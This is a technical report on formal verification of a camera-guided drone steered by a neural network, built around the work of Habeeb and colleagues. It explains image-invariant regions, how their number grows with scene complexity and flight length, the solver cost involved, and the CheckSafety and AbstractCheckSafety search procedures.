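# How far safety verification of camera-guided vehicles scales: region count, scene complexity and solver cost

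## What is being proved about a camera-guided vehicle?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves correctly in every situation its model allows. Engineers apply it to computer chips and safety-critical software. A vehicle that steers by camera is harder to verify because its behaviour depends on a chain of very different parts: the surroundings, the camera that photographs them, a neural network that turns the photograph into a steering command, and the motion that follows.

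People usually gain confidence in a camera-guided vehicle by driving it, on a road or in a simulator. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such tests work on full-scale systems but provide no guarantee. By one estimate, road testing would also take thirty billion miles of driving to guarantee a fatality probability of one in a billion per hour. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) cites this figure as a reason to analyse a computer model instead.

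The same group, based mainly at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, had published its first method a year earlier. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, showed that a program can decide exactly whether a simple camera-guided drone will fly safely through a modelled landscape. The program divides the drone's possible positions into regions and analyses each region as a whole, but its running time rises quickly as the landscape becomes more detailed.

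### The drone

The case study is a Parrot Bebop 2, a small quadcopter with an Odroid XU4 single-board computer that follows roads using its camera. It comes from *Optimizing DNN Architectures for High Speed Autonomous Navigation in GPS Denied Environments* (2019), in which Prakash, Murti and Bhattacharyya thinned out the drone's neural networks so that its modest computer could run them fast enough.

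The camera takes a colour image of 49 by 49 pixels about every 33 milliseconds. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 49 × 49 × 3 = 7,203 numbers. This small network has three convolutional layers, which slide the same filters across the whole image, followed by two fully connected layers. It outputs one of three commands: turn left, go straight or turn right. The network was trained on pictures of roads, and the physical drone flew several roads successfully.

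The proof is about a simplified mathematical model of this drone. In the model, "turn left" means a velocity that points 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, with a forward component of cos 30° (about 0.87) and a sideways component of sin 30° (0.5). The camera does not rotate when the drone turns.

### The scene and the camera

In this field, a 3D scene is a model of the surroundings made of coloured triangles. It consists of a list of vertices, each with three coordinates and a colour, and the triangles that join them. Habeeb and colleagues used the graphics program Blender to draw their scenes, which show roads with tree-like obstacles. The smallest scene has 24 vertices, 36 edges and 16 triangles.

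The camera is a pinhole camera, the standard idealisation in computer graphics. Light passes through a single point and falls on a flat film at a fixed distance, the focal length *l*. To avoid an upside-down picture, graphics programs place an imaginary canvas in front of the pinhole at the same distance. A point that lies *x* to the side, *y* above and *z* ahead of the camera then lands on the canvas at

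(*l*·*x*/*z*, *l*·*y*/*z*).

Dividing a point's position on the canvas by the width and height of a pixel, then rounding down, gives the pixel where the point appears. The drone's camera has a focal length of 35 mm and a canvas about 25 mm wide, so each of its 49 columns is about 0.51 mm across. A tree trunk ten metres ahead and one metre to the right appears 3.5 mm from the centre of the canvas, in the seventh column to the right.

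Rendering, the production of a whole image from the triangles, takes four steps.

1. Discard every triangle outside the camera's field of view, which is a pyramid with its tip at the camera. Where a triangle straddles the boundary, cut off the part outside. This is clipping, and it creates new vertices along the cut.
2. Project the remaining vertices onto the canvas with the formula above.
3. Shift each projected corner to the top-left corner of its pixel, then colour every pixel whose centre lies inside the resulting triangle, blending the colours of the three corners.
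4. Where several triangles cover the same pixel, keep the colour of the nearest.

Because of the rounding in the third step, a small enough movement of the camera leaves every vertex in the same pixel, and the image does not change. The 2023 method therefore works with image-invariant regions, which are sets of camera positions that produce identical images, so the network gives the same command throughout each region.

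### The closed loop and the reach-avoid problem

Camera, network and motion form a closed loop, a cycle in which each movement changes what the camera sees next. Write *p* for the drone's position, img(*p*) for the image from there, *f* for the network, *M* for the matrix that turns a command into a velocity, and τ for the length of a control step. One turn of the loop is then

*p*′ = *p* + τ · *M* · *f*(img(*p*)),

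and the next turn starts from *p*′. The model contains no randomness, so a starting position fixes the entire flight.

The reach-avoid problem, called scene safety in the 2024 paper, is to determine whether every trajectory of a vehicle from a given starting region through a given scene is safe. A trajectory is safe if it is in the target region at the end of some control step and touches no triangle in the scene on the way, including between steps. In most of the 2023 experiments, the starting region is a cube one centimetre on a side, and the target region is everything beyond a plane 9.5 metres ahead.

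Simulation cannot answer this, even for such a small cube, because the cube contains infinitely many starting positions and each simulation tests only one. Flights from neighbouring positions can also diverge. If a vertex crosses a pixel boundary in the image between two such positions, the network may turn one drone left and send the other straight on.

Habeeb and colleagues tested how much this matters on nine cases in which collisions exist, giving two search methods thirty minutes on each. The first method simulated single drone flights from random points in the starting region, beginning with those that seemed most likely to crash. The second moved whole image-invariant regions forward. In seven of the nine cases, the single flights found no collisions, while the region search found between one and twelve. In the two cases with plentiful collisions, the single flights did better, finding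 23 collisions against 8 in one and 15 against 3 in the other, with the first found within a second. Sampling therefore finds common failures quickly, but thirty minutes of it without a crash was weak evidence of safety.

### The vocabulary of verification

A verifier cannot check the positions one by one, so it computes with sets of them. The exact set of positions the drone may have reached after several steps is usually awkward to work with because it is scattered in many small pieces. An abstraction replaces the exact set with a simpler set that contains it, such as a single box around all the pieces. If the box does not touch the tree, none of the positions the drone may have reached touch it either.

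The box also includes some space that no drone can reach. If only this part touches the tree, the verifier has found a spurious collision, which appears in the abstraction but in no trajectory of the model. Refinement can remove it by splitting a region into smaller ones, which makes the abstraction more precise. The verifier cuts the box in two and draws a tighter box around the pieces in each half, and the overlap with the tree may disappear. If the overlap remains after repeated cutting, the verifier looks for an actual trajectory that crashes there.

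How far a method's answers can be trusted depends on whether it is sound and complete. A method is sound if it never returns "safe" when the model contains an unsafe trajectory. A program that always returns "unsafe" is therefore sound, but useless. A method is complete if it always finishes with an answer and never returns "unsafe" when every trajectory in the model is safe. Boxes without refinement are sound but incomplete, because the method returns "unsafe" even if a box overlaps an unsafe region only in a corner that no trajectory reaches.

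An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does much of the reasoning. This program finds values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, or shows that there are none. For example, it can find that *x* = 3 satisfies *x* > 2 and 2*x* < 7, and show that no number satisfies both *x* > 2 and 2*x* < 3. Habeeb and colleagues use the solver Z3. To check for a collision, the solver looks for coordinates that lie both on a given triangle and in the space that the drones sweep through during a step. If it shows that there are none, the result holds for all of the infinitely many points in that space.

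### The assumptions behind the exact results

The 2023 paper proves that its procedure answers "safe" exactly when all trajectories are safe, and "unsafe" otherwise. The 2024 paper gives a similar theorem for a successor procedure that uses interval images, in which each pixel holds a range of colours. Both methods are therefore sound and complete in theory, given enough time and a solver that always returns. Both theorems also depend on simplifications.

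- The camera always points the same way, along the negative *z*-axis of the scene. On a real drone it turns with the body.
- The scene is static. No pedestrian crosses and no branch moves, and since the image depends only on position, the light never changes either.
- Motion is linear. Within each control step the drone flies in a straight line at constant velocity, with no wind and no inertia.
- Every command takes the drone forward by at least a fixed amount. If the minimum forward speed is *c* and the target plane is a distance *D* away, no flight lasts more than about *D*/(*c*·τ) steps. Without this the drone could hover for ever and the search might never end.
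- The vehicle is a point with no volume, so a gap of any width is wide enough for it.

Some of these assumptions would be easier to drop than others. Habeeb and colleagues say that their techniques extend easily to a vehicle with a solid polyhedral shape. For a camera that turns, they propose adding three angles to the three coordinates that make up the state. They expect the region computation to need only a slight change, as long as each change of direction does not depend on position. Realistic flight dynamics would require over-approximating the drone's position at each step, which keeps a method sound but reintroduces spurious collisions, so the method may no longer be complete. Both papers leave moving obstacles to future work.

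Mitra and colleagues place the 2023 tool AirVerif among techniques that model the environment and the sensor with explicit geometry. In their comparison, it assumes a deterministic environment and gives a non-probabilistic guarantee. Several other approaches allow for randomness in the environment, but some of them can offer only a probability of safety.

### What a proof in a synthetic scene is worth

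A proof about the model is useful to the extent that the real vehicle behaves like the model. In 2023 Habeeb and colleagues wrote that simulated trajectories "are known to transfer well to real environments". They supported this by reporting that 62.5% of the behaviours that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a real track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there.

The figures come from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). They are now dated, and they rest on few runs of a single scenario, in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crosses and hesitates. The team picked seven test cases from simulation and drove them 23 times on a track. The 62.5% is five runs out of eight, all from two of the cases, and the 93.3% is fourteen runs out of fifteen. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car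 and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other; one run ended in a collision. The car's software detected obstacles by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so the experiment provides little evidence about cameras. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to yield guarantees about the real system.

In a newer experiment that is closer to the drone case, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*) built a small car and a detailed virtual copy of it, and drove both around matching indoor tracks with obstacles. One driving system was a network that steers directly from camera images, trained on real images from the first room. The other used lidar and a conventional route planner. They also tested mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software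 adds virtual objects to its sensor data.

| Driving system and track | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder track in the first room | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, harder track in the first room | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On an easier track nothing failed in any setting, and the lidar system also had no trouble in the unfamiliar room. To find the cause of the lidar failures, the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so the fault was in perception and not in the steering or motors. There were few runs and the car is toy-sized, but the errors in the second and third rows are the kind that damage a safety proof, because a proof relies wholly on the step from "safe in the model"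 to "safe in reality". That step failed here in seven of eleven runs.

Other recent studies reached similar conclusions. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested the flight-mode logic of small drones and reports that four of six faults found in simulation appeared again in real flight. The other two came from differences between the simulator and the drone. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) judged a simulator by its purpose, since one that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unfit for testing perception. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and called for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs and report every combination of pass and fail.

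No such pairing exists for the verified drone, because both papers by Habeeb and colleagues report verification experiments only in synthetic scenes. The match should be easiest to achieve where the surroundings are known and change little. In 2023 they suggested building triangle models of real test tracks with the reconstruction methods that already exist for cities. In 2024 they added a second vehicle, a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor. The premises are fixed, and only the placement of objects varies a little. They trained the robot's network on computer-generated images of a modelled warehouse, so its response to a real camera has not been tested.

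## What is an image-invariant region, and how many does a scene contain?

The camera captures the same image from every position in an image-invariant region, whereas lidar readings vary continuously with position. In Habeeb and colleagues' 2023 method, the verifier therefore renders one image per region, runs the network on it once and applies the resulting command to every position in the region. It doesn't need to analyse the network's internals.

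The drawback of this simplicity is the number of regions. AirVerif, the 2023 tool, finds them one at a time, and each new region requires at least one solver call.

### The planes that hold a vertex in its pixel

Place the camera at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), looking in the negative *z*-direction, and a vertex at (*x*, *y*, *z*). The vertex lies *d* = *Z* − *z* ahead of the camera. If *l* is the focal length and *w* the width of a pixel, the projection formula puts the vertex in the pixel column

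*a* = ⌊*l*·(*x* − *X*) / (*w*·*d*)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The vertex stays in column *a* as long as the number inside the brackets is at least *a* and less than *a* + 1. Multiplying through by *w*·*d*/*l*, which is positive, turns this into

*a*·*w*·*d*/*l* ≤ *x* − *X* < (*a* + 1)·*w*·*d*/*l*.

The two limits are linear in the camera's coordinates, so each is a plane in the space of camera positions. These planes meet in the vertical line through the vertex. The pixel rows give a second pair of planes, which meet in a horizontal line through the vertex. The four planes enclose a pyramid with its tip at the vertex, and the vertex stays in the same pixel as long as the camera is inside the pyramid.

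Habeeb and colleagues picture each pixel as a beam extending from the camera. The camera can move without changing the image as long as every vertex stays in the same pixel's beam.

At distance *d* from the vertex, the pyramid is *w*·*d*/*l* wide and *h*·*d*/*l* high, where *w* and *h* are the width and height of a pixel and *l* is the focal length. The drone's camera has a focal length of 35 mm and pixels of about 0.51 by 0.38 mm, so the pyramid for a vertex ten metres away is 14.6 cm wide and 10.9 cm high at the camera.

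### From one vertex to a scene

With several vertices, the camera must stay inside all their pyramids, so the region is the intersection of the pyramids. Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle whose corners are at (−1, 6, 180), (2, 6, 180) and (2, 1, 180), in metres. Suppose the drone's camera views it from (0.1, 4.5, 194.5), 14.5 metres away. The limits are then as follows.

- The corner at *x* = −1 keeps its column while the camera's *X* lies between 0.060 and 0.272.
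- The two corners at *x* = 2 keep theirs while *X* lies between 0.092 and 0.304.
- The two corners at *y* = 6 keep their row while the camera's *Y* lies between 4.422 and 4.579.
- The corner at *y* = 1 keeps its row while *Y* lies between 4.473 and 4.630.

All four conditions hold in a rectangle 18 cm wide and 10.7 cm high. The region also has a limited length in the direction of flight, because the triangle's corners move apart in the image as the drone approaches, and eventually at least one must change pixel however the drone adjusts its course. In this example the region is 90 cm long, lying between 13.92 and 14.82 metres from the triangle.

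For a whole scene, the 2023 definition applies the same conditions to every vertex in the field of view. It also requires vertices outside the view to stay outside, and it adds conditions for edges that cross the view's boundary. Together, these conditions form a set of linear constraints that a solver can handle.

### Can a hidden surface come to the front?

The pixels of a triangle's corners fix its outline in the image. Where triangles overlap, the colour of a pixel also depends on which triangle is nearest. The definition contains no condition on depth, but none is needed for triangles that lie wholly inside the view.

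The reason is in the way the renderer computes depth. At the centre of each pixel, it takes a weighted average of the depths of the triangle's three corners:

depth = *b*₀·*d*₀ + *b*₁·*d*₁ + *b*₂·*d*₂.

Habeeb and colleagues (2024) explain that the weights come from the triangle's shape on the pixel grid, after each of its corners has moved to the top-left corner of its pixel. The weights therefore stay fixed within a region, and they always add up to one. If the camera moves back 5 cm within the region, each corner's depth grows by 5 cm, and so does their weighted average. This happens to every triangle at every pixel, so the differences in depth stay the same and the nearest triangle remains the nearest. Sideways and vertical movements don't change any depths.

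The argument fails when the boundary of the view cuts a triangle. Clipping gives the triangle new corners on the boundary, and these slide along the triangle's edges as the camera moves. For example, if a drone flies 5 cm forward over a level road, a tree wholly in view comes 5 cm nearer, but the point where the road meets the bottom of the picture stays the same distance ahead of the camera. This changes the difference in depth between the tree and the road. Where their depths are nearly equal, the nearest triangle can change too, even though every corner stays in its pixel.

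Colours can drift in the same way, because a new corner's colour is a blend of the colours at the two ends of the cut edge. Suppose the top of the view cuts a vertical edge that is five metres long and fades from black to white. Raising the camera by 5 cm moves the cut 5 cm up the edge, which changes the colour there by two or three steps out of 255.

The 2023 proof that all images in a computed region are identical is based only on which pixels the corners and cut points fall in, so it does not cover these cases. A region could contain two slightly different images, and the verifier would run the network on only one. The gap looks repairable. Giving each triangle a single colour would remove the colour drift. The depth of a cut point depends linearly on the camera's position, so conditions that preserve the depth order would only add more planes of the same kind. The 2024 method already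 records a range of depths for cut triangles when it computes interval images.

Even for uncut triangles, the result depends on this simplified renderer. Graphics hardware normally averages the reciprocals of the depths, which is the correct rule in perspective. Under that rule, a point halfway across the image between triangle corners at depths of 10 and 30 metres has a depth of 15 metres, just in front of a wall at 15.01 metres. If the camera moves back by 10 cm, the depth at the halfway point becomes 15.12 metres, just behind the wall, now at 15.11 metres. A verifier for such a renderer would need explicit depth conditions for all overlapping triangles.

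### Estimating the number of regions

Neither paper by Habeeb and colleagues gives a formula for the number of regions, so this report derives its own rough estimate below from the projection formula.

Take a starting cube of side *s* and cut a thin slice through it at right angles to the direction of flight. Suppose that *V* vertices are in view, all at distance *d*. In the slice, the column boundaries of one vertex are vertical lines spaced *w*·*d*/*l* apart, so on average *s*·*l*/(*w*·*d*) of them fall inside the cube. All the vertices together contribute *V* times as many. The row boundaries give horizontal lines in the same way. Since *n* lines divide a square into *n* + 1 strips, the number of rectangles in the slice is roughly

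(1 + *V*·*s*·*l*/(*w*·*d*)) · (1 + *V*·*s*·*l*/(*h*·*d*)).

The formula assumes that the vertices are scattered independently, so that their boundaries rarely coincide, but real scenes often break this assumption. In the example above, two of the triangle's three corners share their column boundaries because one is directly above the other, and buildings contain many such pairs. The formula also ignores edges cut by the boundary of the view, which would add regions. A real scene also has vertices at many distances, and a vertex at five metres counts as much in the formula as two at ten metres.

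For the drone's camera, a 1 cm cube and a distance of ten metres, each vertex contributes on average 0.068 vertical and 0.092 horizontal lines. The smallest scene from 2023 has 24 vertices, for which the formula gives 2.6 × 3.2, or about 8 rectangles. For 1,000 vertices, it gives 69 × 93, or about 6,400.

The whole cube contains more regions than one slice because the boundary planes lean at different angles, so some of them cross between the front and the back of the cube. At each crossing, one strip of regions closes and another opens. If the vertices lie evenly across the image, about a quarter of all pairs of upright planes cross inside the cube. With 1,000 vertices, a slice has 68 upright planes, and these cross about 560 times within the cube. Each crossing opens a strip of about 93 new regions. Crossings among the other planes add about as many new regions again. The total is about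 110,000 regions for 1,000 vertices and about 12 for 24 vertices.

The table applies the same estimate to a larger cube and to a sharper camera, which has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels on a canvas of the same size. Habeeb and colleagues used this camera for several illustrations in 2023, though not for the drone's network. All vertices are ten metres from the camera.

| Camera and cube | Vertices in view | Regions in one slice | Regions in the whole cube |
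|---|---|---|---|
| 49 × 49 pixels, 1 cm | 24 | 8 | 12 |
| 49 × 49 pixels, 1 cm | 1,000 | 6,400 | 110,000 |
| 49 × 49 pixels, 3 cm | 24 | 45 | 100 |
| 49 × 49 pixels, 3 cm | 1,000 | 57,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 1 cm | 24 | 3,200 | 41,000 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, 1 cm | 1,000 | 5.4 million | 2.7 billion |

Once a scene has many vertices, doubling their number multiplies the number of regions in a slice by about four and the number in the cube by about eight. Doubling the side of the cube has the same effect.

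Resolution matters most in practice, because the drone's 49 by 49 pixels are far fewer than an ordinary camera provides. For the example triangle, the sharper camera shrinks the region from 18 by 10.7 cm to 2.6 by 5.8 mm. At the higher resolution, even a scene with 24 vertices has tens of thousands of regions in a 1 cm cube. The method is feasible only because the drone's network uses such coarse images.

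Few measured counts are available to test the estimate. Habeeb and colleagues report in 2024 that AirVerif ran for more than nine hours on a 1 cm starting cube in a scene called Buildings, which has 5,187 edges. It had found 22 regions and had not finished. If even 1,000 of the scene's vertices were in view, the estimate suggests that 22 was a tiny fraction of the total.

The published results show the effect of cube size more clearly. In a scene with 39 edges, AirVerif proved safety from a 1 cm cube in 126 seconds. From a 3 cm cube, where a collision was possible, it hung without returning an answer. In the 2023 experiments, the solver ran out of time on a 1 cm cube in a scene with 786 vertices, so Habeeb and colleagues divided the cube into smaller blocks. AirVerif then proved safety for one 0.5 by 0.5 by 1 cm block in 16 minutes. By the estimate, such a block holds about a quarter of the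 regions in the full cube. Dividing the cube makes each run manageable, but the remaining blocks must still be checked before the whole cube is proved safe.

### What geometry says about the worst case

Mathematicians have long known how many pieces a given number of planes can cut out of space. The general formula, which the mathematical *note on topics of regions separated by boundaries* derives for any number of dimensions, gives for *m* planes in ordinary space at most

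1 + *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/6

pieces. Three planes make up to 8 pieces and ten planes up to 176. For large *m* the last term dominates, so the number grows with the cube of the number of planes. The maximum occurs when the planes are in general position, which means that every three of them meet in exactly one point and no four pass through the same point.

Each vertex adds 100 planes, because the 49 pixel columns have 50 boundaries and so do the 49 rows. The smallest scene therefore has 2,400 planes, and the formula allows up to 2.3 billion pieces across all of space. Few planes pass through a given 1 cm cube. In a scene with 1,000 vertices, about 185 do, and they could cut the cube into at most 1.06 million pieces. The estimate of 110,000 is about a ninth of that, because most pairs of planes cross outside the cube and the planes are far from general position. For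 example, the planes that bound pixel columns are all vertical, so no three of them can meet at a single point.

Computer vision has a related concept, the aspect graph, whose worst-case size grows much faster. It divides viewpoints by the structure of what an observer would see from them. Agarwal and Sharir (1994), in *On the Number of Views of Polyhedral Terrains*, define a view by sending rays from the viewpoint in every direction and recording which face each ray hits first, which produces a map of visible faces. Two neighbouring viewpoints have the same aspect if the camera can move from one to the other without any vertex, edge or face of the map appearing or disappearing. The sizes and positions of the faces may change.

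The number of aspects can grow as *n*³ for a convex object with *n* faces, and as *n*⁹ for an arbitrary scene of flat-faced objects. Agarwal and Sharir proved that for terrains, which are surfaces with a single height above each point of the ground, the number grows at most slightly faster than *n*⁸. Known examples come close to this bound.

The high powers arise because objects hide one another. The structure of a view can change wherever a line of sight touches three edges at once. There are about *n*³ ways to choose three edges, and each choice can produce a curved surface of viewpoints where this happens. Any three of these surfaces can meet in a point, which gives up to about (*n*³)³ = *n*⁹ meeting points. The number of pieces grows at the same rate.

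A pixel boundary involves only one vertex at a time, so the number of image-invariant regions grows at most as the cube of the number of vertices, ignoring edges cut by the view. Unlike the number of aspects, it also depends on the camera. As pixels get finer, the image-invariant regions shrink towards single points while the aspects stay the same. A verifier cannot use aspects instead, because the road can move from one side of the image to the other within a single aspect, and the network's command may change along the way.

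Shimshoni and Ponce added limited camera resolution to the theory in *Finite-resolution aspect graphs of polyhedral objects*. Their camera cannot separate two image points closer together than a fixed threshold. Some views that would differ at perfect resolution therefore become equivalent, while others that would appear only from an exact alignment appear over a range of viewpoints. Their regions still group images by structure, whereas the drone's network responds to the colour of each pixel.

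### Regions that are smaller than necessary

The regions that AirVerif computes can be smaller than the largest sets of positions with identical images, because its conditions guarantee that the image stays the same, but the image often stays the same even when they fail.

- A vertex may be hidden behind another object. The definition covers every vertex in the field of view, including those that no pixel shows.
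- A vertex may lie in the middle of a surface with a single colour. A white wall made of several triangles looks the same wherever their shared corner falls.
- A triangle may be so small or so thin that it contains no pixel centre. It then contributes nothing to the image, but its corners still add boundaries.

These extra regions add work but do not make the verifier unsound, since dividing a region further never puts two different images together. Suppose a wall hides a room with 1,000 vertices of furniture from a drone that sees 24 other vertices. By the estimate above, the furniture raises the number of regions in a slice from 8 to over 6,000 without changing a pixel in any image. Removing surfaces that are hidden from every position in the cube would avoid this, but the program would first have to prove that they are hidden.

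*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) groups camera poses that produce exactly the same image into classes, without computing the boundaries of those classes. It replaces the renderer with a neural network that generates an image from a pose, which consists of three coordinates and three angles. The method generates an image at every point of a regular grid of poses, and the paper argues that a fine enough grid reaches every class. The grid spacing has to be smaller than the inverse of the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the pose changes. Such a grid requires a lot of computation in six dimensions, since even ten steps along each produce a million images.

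AirVerif uses the solver to find a position outside all the regions found so far, computes the region around that position, and repeats this until the solver shows that no position is left. A grid of positions would not guarantee finding every region in the triangle scenes. Their images jump when a vertex crosses a pixel boundary, so the rate of change has no upper limit. Where two boundaries almost coincide, the region between them can be thinner than any grid spacing chosen in advance.

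## How do the regions multiply as the vehicle moves?

Dividing the starting cube into regions covers only the first image. After one control step, the drone has moved to where the region boundaries are different. Positions that shared one image before the step may lead to several images after it, so the verifier has to divide space again at every step until the drone reaches the target.

In 2023, Habeeb and colleagues proposed three ways to organise this search. CheckSafety follows every piece separately, and AbstractCheckSafety merges pieces that receive the same command. FindCollisions looks for crashes without attempting to prove safety.

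### CheckSafety, step by step

The procedure begins with the starting region as its current region.

1. Divide the current region into image-invariant regions.
2. Take one of them, render its image, run the network on it once and convert the command into a velocity.
3. Move the region by that velocity times the length of a control step. Every position moves by the same amount, so the region keeps its shape and size.
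4. Form the convex hull of the old and new regions, which is the smallest convex body that contains both. This is the sweep. If it touches a triangle of the scene, return "unsafe".
5. Cut off the part of the moved region that lies in the target. If anything is left, make it the current region and go back to the first step.
6. If nothing is left, go back to the latest division that still has unexplored regions. If there is none, return "safe".

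This is a depth-first search, which follows one piece all the way to the target before it starts on the next.

The answer is exact for convex regions. All the drones in such a region fly parallel lines of equal length, and together these lines fill the hull, so if the hull touches a tree, some drone hits that tree. Every possible flight also lies inside some chain of regions, so the search cannot miss a crash. However, the condition that a vertex outside the view must stay outside can make a region non-convex, and the hull of a non-convex region includes positions that do not belong to it. Cutting such a region into convex parts first would keep the answer exact.

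To show that the search always ends, Habeeb and colleagues compare it to a game devised by the logician Raymond Smullyan. A box holds numbered balls, and the player repeatedly swaps one ball for any finite number of balls with lower numbers. The box eventually empties, however many balls the player adds.

Here each region is a ball, and the ball's number is the region's greatest distance from the target divided by the guaranteed minimum progress per step, rounded up. Each step replaces a region with finitely many pieces with lower numbers.

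### How fast the paths multiply

Suppose every region splits into *r* pieces at each step. One region becomes *r* pieces after one step, *r*² after two and *rⁿ* after *n*. The verifier has to follow each piece as a separate path.

| Pieces per step | Paths after 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 27 | 729 | 531,441 |
| 12 | 1,728 | 3.0 million | 8.9 trillion |

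The last row uses the earlier estimate of 12 regions for a 1 cm cube in the smallest scene. The middle row is also the largest possible number of command sequences, because the network has only three outputs. On two paths with the same command sequence, the drone makes the same movements and only the images along the way differ.

Twelve steps is a realistic length for these experiments. In 2024 Habeeb and colleagues verified a 10.5-metre flight through the smallest scene with a search tree of 12 nodes. Each node had three possible commands, and the analysis ruled out 24 of the 36. That left one command per node, so every drone in the starting cube made the same 12 movements.

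Each of those steps covers nearly a metre. The real drone takes a picture about every 33 milliseconds, so it would have to fly at about 100 kilometres per hour to cover a metre between pictures. At one metre per second, the same flight would take more than 300 steps. The experiments therefore seem to use far fewer steps than a slow real flight would need.

Habeeb and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the number of steps. The formula *rⁿ* overstates it, however, because a small piece is less likely than a large one to lie across a boundary. Suppose all positions in a strip receive the same command at every step, and one new boundary crosses the strip each time. The first boundary cuts the strip into two pieces, and the second cuts only one of those, which makes three. After 12 steps there are 13 pieces, whereas *rⁿ* with *r* = 2 gives 4,096.

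The number of regions grows faster when drones receive different commands, because they then arrive in different places and meet different boundaries. Neither paper mentions that this growth has a limit. Each command always moves the drone by the same amount in the same direction, so its position depends on how many times it has turned left, gone straight and turned right, but not on the order. After *n* steps there are (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 possible displacements, or 91 after 12 steps.

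We can take the region boundaries around every place the drone could have reached, shift them back by the corresponding displacement, and draw them all in the starting cube, which they divide into cells. Any two starting positions in the same cell produce the same images throughout the flight. The number of planes grows as *n*³, and the number of cells grows at most as the cube of that, or *n*⁹, which is slower than exponential growth in the long run.

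It helps little over short flights. In the smallest scene, about four planes cross a 1 cm cube. Twelve steps would bring together roughly 1,400 planes, which could form more than 400 million cells.

CheckSafety settled 9 of the 18 verification cases in the 2023 paper. In the other 9, it reached the 30-minute limit after proving between 9 and 86 paths safe. The paper does not report how many paths remained.

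### Merging pieces that receive the same command

AbstractCheckSafety uses the small number of commands. It divides the current region as before and runs the network on each image, but then groups the regions by command. It moves the convex hull of each group as a single region and divides the result again.

With three commands, a hull has at most three successors. If all the regions in a hull receive the same command, the hull has only one successor, and merging adds no false positions because the regions together fill the hull.

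The hull of two separate regions includes the gap between them, and drones that start in the gap may receive a different command. A collision in the moved hull may therefore be a false positive, so the procedure checks each one by working backwards.

1. Test the regions of the group one at a time. If none of their own sweeps touches the obstacle, the collision is spurious.
2. If one does, keep only the part of that region from which the drone hits the obstacle.
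3. Shift this part back by the previous command and intersect it with each region of the previous group.
4. If an overlap remains, repeat the third step from there. An overlap that survives back to the starting region proves that the collision is real. If every overlap vanishes on the way, the collision is spurious and the search continues.

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a starting region that divides into four. Two of these, R1 and R2, receive the same command and form a group. Their hull moves forward and divides into R3 and R4, which again share a command. The hull of R3 and R4 then moves and hits a triangle.

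The measurements in this example are invented, because the illustration has none. Suppose R1 covers sideways positions from 0 to 2 mm, R2 covers 8 to 10 mm, and the other two starting regions lie between them. The hull of R1 and R2 covers 0 to 10 mm. This hull moves straight ahead and divides into R3, from 0 to 3 mm, and R4, from 3 to 10 mm.

Now suppose the drones that hit the triangle are those in R4 between 4 and 6 mm. Shifted back, this part still lies between 4 and 6 mm and overlaps neither R1 nor R2. Drones that start there belong to the other group and fly elsewhere, so the collision is spurious. If the colliding part were instead in R3 between 1 and 2 mm, it would fall inside R1, so the collision would be real and the procedure would return "unsafe".

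This backward check makes AbstractCheckSafety as exact as CheckSafety, although it works with hulls. The computation it needs depends on how often hulls touch obstacles. In the worst case, the check repeats the detailed search in reverse, but only for the positions that lead to the obstacle.

### What merging saves

Merging reduces the number of paths. In the smallest scene all the drones make the same movements, so a single chain of hulls replaces the separate paths. AbstractCheckSafety settled all 18 cases, including the nine in which CheckSafety ran out of time, but it had no time limit and some of its runs took longer than 30 minutes.

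AbstractCheckSafety still has to generate every region, because it can sort regions by command only after it has found each one, rendered its image and run the network. Every new hull must therefore be divided completely into regions. Habeeb and colleagues name this as the remaining obstacle to scaling. CheckSafety is sometimes faster in unsafe scenes because it can follow the first region it finds to a collision with a tree while AbstractCheckSafety is still listing the regions of the starting cube.

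The solver failed to complete this list of regions for one starting cube in the largest scene, which has 786 edges. AirVerif continued with the regions it had and found a collision, which is valid because those regions are genuine. If it had found no collision, the missing regions could still have contained one.

AbstractCheckSafety also merges only within a single hull. It follows a drone that turns left and then right separately from one that turns right and then left, even though both end up with the same displacement. Merging all hulls with the same displacement would leave at most 91 sets after 12 steps, whereas the tree of commands could have 531,441 branches. But the backward check would then have to follow several possible histories for each set.

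In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) merged regions across branches. They studied a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks take distances, angles and speeds as input and select one of five turn commands. Over 20 one-second steps, there are up to 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible command sequences. The method avoids tracking each one separately by setting a fixed limit on the number of boxes of states. Whenever the number exceeds that limit, the method replaces the two closest boxes that share a command with one box that contains both.

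The work then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the boxes include states that no aircraft reaches. With at most five boxes, the analysis took 12 days and proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. The rest remained undecided because the method has no backward check to tell real collisions from spurious ones.

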